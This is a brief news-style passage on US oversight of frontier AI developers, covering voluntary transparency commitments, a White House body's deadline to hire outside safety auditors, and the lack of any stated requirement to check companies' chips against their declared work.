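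The White House has relied largely on companies' cooperation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that the developers' transparency commitments were "ultimately only voluntary". The SI Force, a White House body, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could compare a company's chips with its declared work, but Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement to do so and no penalty if the company can't explain a gap.
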